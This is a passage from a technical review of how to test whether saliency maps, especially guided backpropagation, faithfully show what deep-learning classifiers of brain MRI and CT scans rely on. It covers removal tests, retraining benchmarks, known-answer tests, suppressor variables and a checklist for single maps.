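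Integrated gradients, gradient × input and two other methods highlighted structures that change with age, such as the ventricles. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing inside the brain, and Guo and colleagues judged them uninformative.

One of the successful methods, however, was the plain gradient with all values outside the brain set to zero. Inside the brain, this map is identical to the unmasked gradient, which failed. In a test with artificially enlarged ventricles, the unmasked version typically scored over 75% lower, solely because it lacked the mask. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black reference image are masked automatically, because the voxels outside a skull-stripped brain are zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that guided maps might also benefit from masking but did not test this, so their ranking doesn't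 establish that guided maps are worse than integrated gradients inside the brain.

### Agreement between methods

Two methods can also agree because their formulas are similar. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient × input, both of which multiply by the input. The plain gradient's correlation with integrated gradients was as low as −0.35. The paper treats the high correlations as consistency between related methods, not proof that either is faithful.

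*A Multimodal Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (2026) takes a more favourable view, that agreement between methods can be useful evidence that an explanation is robust. The two positions are compatible if "robust" means only that the result doesn't depend on the choice of method, since methods that share a flaw can agree on a wrong answer.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they would fail in the same way, as guided backpropagation and integrated gradients might have done in the Parkinson's study. Jiménez-Farfán and colleagues also judged by eye how similar the maps were, and they processed the two kinds differently. For integrated gradients, they averaged squared values over five noisy copies of each scan and kept only the values above the 90th percentile. They didn't apply that cut-off to the guided backpropagation maps, which may be why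 the differences found with integrated gradients covered a smaller area.

In Rieke and colleagues' study, occlusion and guided backpropagation both emphasized the temporal lobe. This agreement is better evidence than the similarity between the study's two gradient methods, because occlusion uses neither gradients nor a modified backward rule. However, it comes from one network with 77% accuracy, and the guided maps gave the two leading temporal regions only about an eighth of the total, compared with almost half in brain-area occlusion.

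## Tests of whether the highlighted voxels matter to the model

Two kinds of test evaluate a saliency map more directly than a comparison with other maps does. In a removal test, researchers delete or restore voxels in order of their score and measure how the model's output changes. In a known-answer test, they set in advance which voxels are relevant and check whether the map highlights them. Most published removal and known-answer tests of guided backpropagation used 2D images.

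### Deletion and insertion curves

A program draws a deletion curve by replacing parts of a scan with an uninformative value, highest-scoring parts first, and recording the probability of the chosen class after each step. A small area under the curve means that the map gave high scores to parts the prediction depended on. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better.

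Suppose a scan is divided into four blocks and the network gives it a 0.9 probability of Alzheimer's disease. Removing block A lowers the probability by 0.4, B by 0.3, C by 0.1 and D by 0, regardless of the order in which they are removed.

| Order of removal | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
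| Random order, on average | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

The areas are those under straight lines joining the points, with a horizontal axis from 0 to 1. An area of 0.325 is good here only because a random order gives 0.5, so every removal test needs a random baseline.

Deletion and insertion can disagree when parts of the scan carry the same information. Suppose the network's probability stays at 0.9 as long as either the left or the right hippocampus is intact, and two other blocks have no effect on it. A map that ranks both hippocampi at the top has a deletion area of 0.4, while one that ranks the left hippocampus first and the right one last has a deletion area of 0.8. Both maps have an insertion area of 0.8, because restoring the left hippocampus is enough.

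### Removing pixels and retraining

A network may lose confidence just because an image with parts removed is unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

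The remove and retrain (ROAR) test removes the highest-scoring pixels from both the training and the test images, then trains five networks from scratch. If the map found important pixels, these networks should do badly. Its developers showed why retraining matters with a small artificial dataset of 16 variables, four of them informative. They ranked the variables in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until they began to remove the informative variables.

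The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, after 90% of the pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better saliency method.

| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
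| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Guided maps of 15 noisy copies, squared and averaged | 15.53 | 5.21 | 24.95 |

At this level, guided backpropagation was worse than a random order on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues' figures show it slightly ahead when they removed only 10% of the pixels, although they write that it was worse at every level. On Birdsnap, for example, removing 10% left accuracy at 58.47% with guided maps and 60.11% with the random order.

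Using signed values probably explains part of the poor result. A guided map tends to be positive on one side of an edge and negative on the other, so removing the top 90% of pixels leaves the most negative 10%, which still trace the outlines of objects. On Birdsnap, networks trained with 90% of the pixels missing were more accurate than networks trained with 50% missing (59.76% against 55.47%). When the researchers squared the guided values first, so that only their size counted, the result at 90% improved by about 8 percentage points, and guided maps became slightly better than random.

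Squaring the values and averaging them over noisy copies of the image helped far more. MONAI's default formula for smooth guided backpropagation also combines squared values, so it ranks voxels in the same order as this method. The result gives the formula some support, although the evidence comes from photographs and the best noise level for a scan may be quite different.

Hooker and colleagues don't know why the squared averages work so well, but they noticed that these maps remove whole objects, while single maps remove scattered pixels. Single maps may do worse because a network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) offers some support for this explanation. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, removing the pixels chosen by guided maps did not lower accuracy until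 70% were gone, whereas Grad-CAM's smooth maps did much better. The researchers then smoothed the maps of another method, and its results rose to about Grad-CAM's level. ROAR therefore partly measures how compact a map is. Neighbouring voxels in a brain scan are also very similar, so a removal test on scans should take out whole regions.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. For example, if a guided map traces the outline of a bird, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Retraining also means that the test examines a different network from the one that produced the map. If accuracy stays high, the removed pixels may still have mattered to the original network, because the new one can learn to use other pixels that carry the same information.

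Guided maps clearly beat the plain gradient in the blurring test by Binder and colleagues, which, unlike ROAR, removed whole regions and did not retrain the network. This result and Hooker and colleagues' result can both be right, because blurring measures what changes the existing network's output, while ROAR measures what information a new network can no longer learn.

The amount of training ROAR requires is a serious obstacle for 3D scans. Testing five levels of removal with five training runs each requires training 25 new networks for every saliency method. A dataset of a few hundred patients may also be too small to train networks whose accuracy is stable enough to compare.

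### What to put in the holes

Without retraining, the result depends heavily on the replacement value. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI volumes as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared removing patches by filling them with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the scan, and by attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore them. The table gives the deletion areas for methods that explain a specific class.

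| Removal method | Random order | Best saliency method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black patches, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished them from a random order. The black value was far outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and the network's predictions probably stopped being useful after a few patches were blacked out, whichever ones they were. With attention masking, the test clearly distinguished the same methods from the random order.

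A 3D convolutional network has no attention to mask, but Poolpol and colleagues found that replacing voxels with the lowest intensity in the scan made nearly as large a difference as masking attention. This suggests that a value within the normal range may be good enough for a removal test. However, this is one result from a model with only 57% accuracy, and they did not test guided backpropagation, so their results don't show how guided maps would do in such a test.

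It also suggests a fairer comparison for methods with weak class sensitivity, using class-averaged maps from other methods. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order. A guided map could likewise score badly because it lacks information about the class, even if it highlights places that matter to the network in general. Including the class-averaged maps would help to show whether a bad score has this cause or whether the highlighted places matter little to the network.

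In a medical scan, an ordinary intensity can also represent a specific substance, such as fluid or air. Fluid is nearly black on a T1-weighted image, so the network may respond to a blacked-out hippocampus as it would to severe shrinkage. The Alzheimer's score could then rise, and a deletion test would make an important region appear unimportant or even like evidence against the disease. In *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) set removed CT voxels to zero after rescaling the intensities, which gives those voxels the intensity of air.

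Chrabaszcz and colleagues also use a measure other than the deletion curve. They remove random sets of voxels and test whether the change in output correlates with the scores the map assigns them. This is a reasonable test for methods whose scores are meant to add up to the output. Guided backpropagation's values do not add up this way, so a guided map could do poorly even if it ranked the voxels sensibly. The study did not include guided backpropagation, and no published removal test seems to cover guided maps from a 3D classifier of structural MRI or CT scans.

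### A known answer in 3D: change within a patient

The best result for guided backpropagation on 3D scans comes from a known-answer test. In *ICAM-reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) trained a 3D ResNet to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes it. The test set was 61 people scanned both before and after they developed Alzheimer's disease. The researchers aligned each person's two scans and used the difference between them as the reference map. They then correlated this map with the absolute values of each saliency map inside the brain, once for each direction of change between the two diagnoses.

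| Method | Alzheimer's to impairment | Impairment to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.339 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.321 | 0.461 |
| Occlusion | 0.360 | 0.354 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.404 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.541 | 0.532 |
| ICAM-reg | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| ICAM | 0.683 | 0.652 |

Guided backpropagation was clearly the best of the methods that explain an existing classifier. ICAM and ICAM-reg, the researchers' own systems, instead generate a version of the scan with the other diagnosis and show what had to change.

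These scores measure how well a map matches the changes in a patient's brain, which may not be what the classifier used. The network could have used the hippocampus alone, in which case a faithful map would have missed most of the reference map. Bass and colleagues argue that a classifier needs only the most consistent features, which is why they built a system meant to find the less consistent ones too.

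The reference map also gives an advantage to any method that highlights edges. When a ventricle grows, two aligned scans differ mainly along its border. In the earlier row of eight voxels, the patient's ventricle extended one voxel further than the healthy person's, so the scans differed at a single voxel. A simple edge filter, which compares the two neighbours of each voxel, marks two voxels at the border. For either scan, its output has a correlation of 0.65 with the difference between the two scans. A real brain also has many edges that stay in place, which would lower this correlation. But Bass and colleagues' comparison includes no edge filter, so it can't show how much of guided backpropagation's lead came from the network.

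### Known answers in 2D

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) checked whether pixels inside marked abnormalities scored higher than pixels outside them. They used two datasets of 2D chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and the other with boxes around areas of pneumonia. For comparison, they averaged all the marked areas from the training and validation images into one fixed map, which uses neither the network nor the patient's X-ray. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked area scores higher than a random pixel outside it.

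| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| Plain gradient | 0.697 | 0.787 |
| Fixed average map | 0.730 | 0.886 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.874 | 0.947 |

Guided maps were no better than the fixed average map on either dataset, including by the study's main measure, which gives more weight to small areas. Guided maps from a network with random weights located pneumonia about as well as those from the trained network, but the trained network's maps were significantly better at locating pneumothorax.

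Arun and colleagues applied three further criteria. Guided backpropagation passed the weight randomisation test on both datasets, but only once the lowest layer was randomised. Its maps from two training runs of the same architecture met the structural similarity cut-off of 0.5 for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax. Maps from two different architectures fell below the cut-off on both datasets. All eight methods in the study failed at least one criterion, and the researchers recommend that anyone who mainly needs to locate abnormalities use a network trained for that task.

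Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, came closer to controlling what the network could use. They took 2D slices from the brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial white lesions to each slice, round in half of the slices and irregular in the other half. The networks had to classify each slice by lesion shape, so only the lesions revealed the answer.

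To score a map, they counted the pixels in the lesions, selected the same number of pixels with the highest values in the map and computed the share that fell inside the lesions. If the lesions cover 400 pixels and 300 of the top 400 lie within them, the score is 0.75. They tested guided backpropagation and six other methods on versions of VGG-16, with two edge filters and a network with random weights as baselines. The paper presents the scores only as box plots.

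The most useful result for guided maps comes from comparing networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs with networks pre-trained to tell men's brain slices from women's. Guided maps from the networks pre-trained on photographs contained more of the brain's structure and, in some settings, located the lesions considerably less well. Among networks of similar accuracy, pre-training on MRI gave better explanations with every method. How much a guided map copies the anatomy therefore depends on what the network has learned.

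Oliveira and colleagues also found that the quality of individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even among correctly classified slices, so a method that scores well on average can still mislead a clinician about a particular patient.

Their lesions are bright shapes with fairly sharp borders, which an edge filter may also find. An artificial functional MRI dataset by McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, deals with this problem better. Each 2D image belongs to one of three classes and has six active spots. One spot is unique to the class, two also appear in one other class, and three appear in every class. The reference map for a class is its pattern minus the average pattern of all three classes:

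| Spot | In class A's pattern | In the average pattern | In the reference map for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| In A and B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| In all classes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only in B | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| In B and C | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |

A map that copied the image would highlight all six active spots equally, although three are unrelated to the class. Its correlation would be only about 0.48 with the reference map and about 0.20 with the noise that the researchers added. They did not run guided backpropagation, and used the gradient multiplied by the input to represent all methods that follow the image too closely. Guided maps follow the image for a different reason, so their score on this test is unknown. A 3D version of the test would be easy to build from real scans by planting some marks in every scan and others only in patients' scans.

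### Why overlap with a lesion is not faithfulness

A map can match a lesion without showing what the model used, or miss the lesion because the model used something else. In Arun and colleagues' X-rays, for instance, a chest tube suggests a collapsed lung because doctors use such tubes to treat it. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful map would highlight it even outside the outlined area, which would lower the map's score.

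*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) shows on brain tumour MRI that localization can improve without faithfulness improving. The researchers used 3,064 2D slices from 233 patients, covering three types of tumour. They trained one version of their network normally and the other with an added goal, which rewarded Grad-CAM maps that moved with the image when the researchers flipped or cropped it.

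| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added goal | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Effect of removing whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

The added goal made the maps overlap more with the tumours, but the three removal measures gave conflicting results on whether the maps had become more faithful. The study used only Grad-CAM, one type of network and one random seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But one clear case of overlap rising without a consistent gain in faithfulness is enough to rule out using overlap in place of a removal test.

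For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, yet the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Grad-CAM may have missed what the networks used, or the networks may have relied on something outside the tumour. The second explanation is realistic in this dataset. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type from non-tumour information, such as which slice someone had chosen to represent the patient. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy alone could be enough to identify a pituitary tumour.

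### Voxels that help the model but have no link to the disease

Even a map that passes every removal test may highlight tissue that has nothing to do with the disease. The reason is suppressor variables, which help a model to cancel noise in other variables. In the earlier example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor was as bright as the voxel with the disease signal. It can also be much brighter. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the general form. Let s be the disease signal and n the noise:

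x₁ = a·s + d·n

x₂ = e·n

best model = x₁/a − (d / (a·e))·x₂ = s

With a = 1, d = 2 and e = 0.5, the best model is x₁ − 4x₂. In a linear model, a guided map equals the plain gradient, so it assigns 1 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. The value for the voxel with no link to the disease is four times as large in magnitude as the value for the voxel that carries the signal.

Removal tests would confirm that x₂ matters, because replacing it with its average leaves the noise in the output and makes the diagnosis worse. Retraining would not help, because a new network that sees only x₁ cannot separate the signal from the noise. A known-answer test, however, could penalise a map for highlighting x₂. In Oliveira and colleagues' slices, for example, a network may use the brain tissue around a lesion to work out how much of the brightness inside it comes from the lesion. A faithful map would then highlight pixels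 outside the "correct" area.

Head size could act as a suppressor in a real scan. People with larger heads tend to have a larger hippocampus, so a network that detects shrinkage can do better if it also measures the skull. Even if head size had no association with the disease, the skull would be bright in a faithful map, and using it would be legitimate. A bright skull therefore doesn't always mean the network has learned a shortcut, and a bright patch of cortex may not be diseased.

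Suppressors also complicate fairness checks. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected attribute, such as a patient's sex, does not prove that the model predicts the outcome from it. Saliency methods also cannot distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a variable linked to both the scan and the disease (*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, 2023). A confounder can make a model fail in a new hospital, whereas correcting for a suppressor may help it work there.

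For linear models, a simple remedy is to show each voxel's covariance with the model's output across many scans instead of its weight. In the example, the output is s, so x₂ gets a value of zero. Researchers can run the same calculation on a deep network's class score, but the result describes a group of people rather than one patient. It also highlights voxels that the network doesn't use but that vary with the ones it does.

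Wilming and colleagues propose that a voxel should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the disease. This rule is sensible for finding disease markers, but it can miss real signs of disease when applied to one voxel at a time. Suppose patients have one hippocampus smaller than the other, and the smaller one is equally often the left or the right. The size of each side alone might have the same distribution in patients and healthy people, even though the difference between the sides identifies the patients perfectly.

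### Checks for one guided map

The following checks are for a single map of one patient's 3D scan; group maps need their own controls. The checks run roughly from least to most demanding and assume that the software applied the guided rule.

1. **Explain the other classes.** Make guided maps for every class score and for the difference between the top two. If they all look the same, the map cannot show why the network chose this diagnosis over another. If they differ, that rules out a map that ignores the class entirely.

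2. **Run an edge filter on the scan.** Compare its output with the absolute values of the guided map inside the brain. A clear difference rules out simple edge copying, whereas a close match leaves it possible.

3. **Randomise the weights.** Do this for the upper layers alone and for the whole network. A map that changes in both cases does not come only from the scan and the network's design.

4. **Replace the highlighted region.** Fill it with the same region from several other people's aligned scans, so that the replacement looks like real tissue, and record the change in the class score. Then do the same with 19 other regions of similar size, tissue and edge strength. If the highlighted region were no different from the others, it would cause the largest change only 1 time in 20. A large change therefore makes it unlikely that the region is irrelevant to the score. A small change does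 not rule out that the network uses it, because another region may carry the same information. Replacing both sides of the brain together helps with that.

5. **Plant a known answer.** Add a faint mark to some of the training scans, train a network of the same design to detect it, and see whether guided maps find the mark among equally sharp edges that are irrelevant. If they fail, the method is unsuitable for this kind of network and scan. Success rules out only that general failure, since the real disease may be much harder to see than the mark.

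6. **Look for the disease in the scans themselves.** Measure the highlighted region in patients and healthy people who played no part in making the map, and compare left and right as well as each side alone. A reliable difference that remains after adjusting for age, head size and scanner rules out that the region is merely a suppressor.
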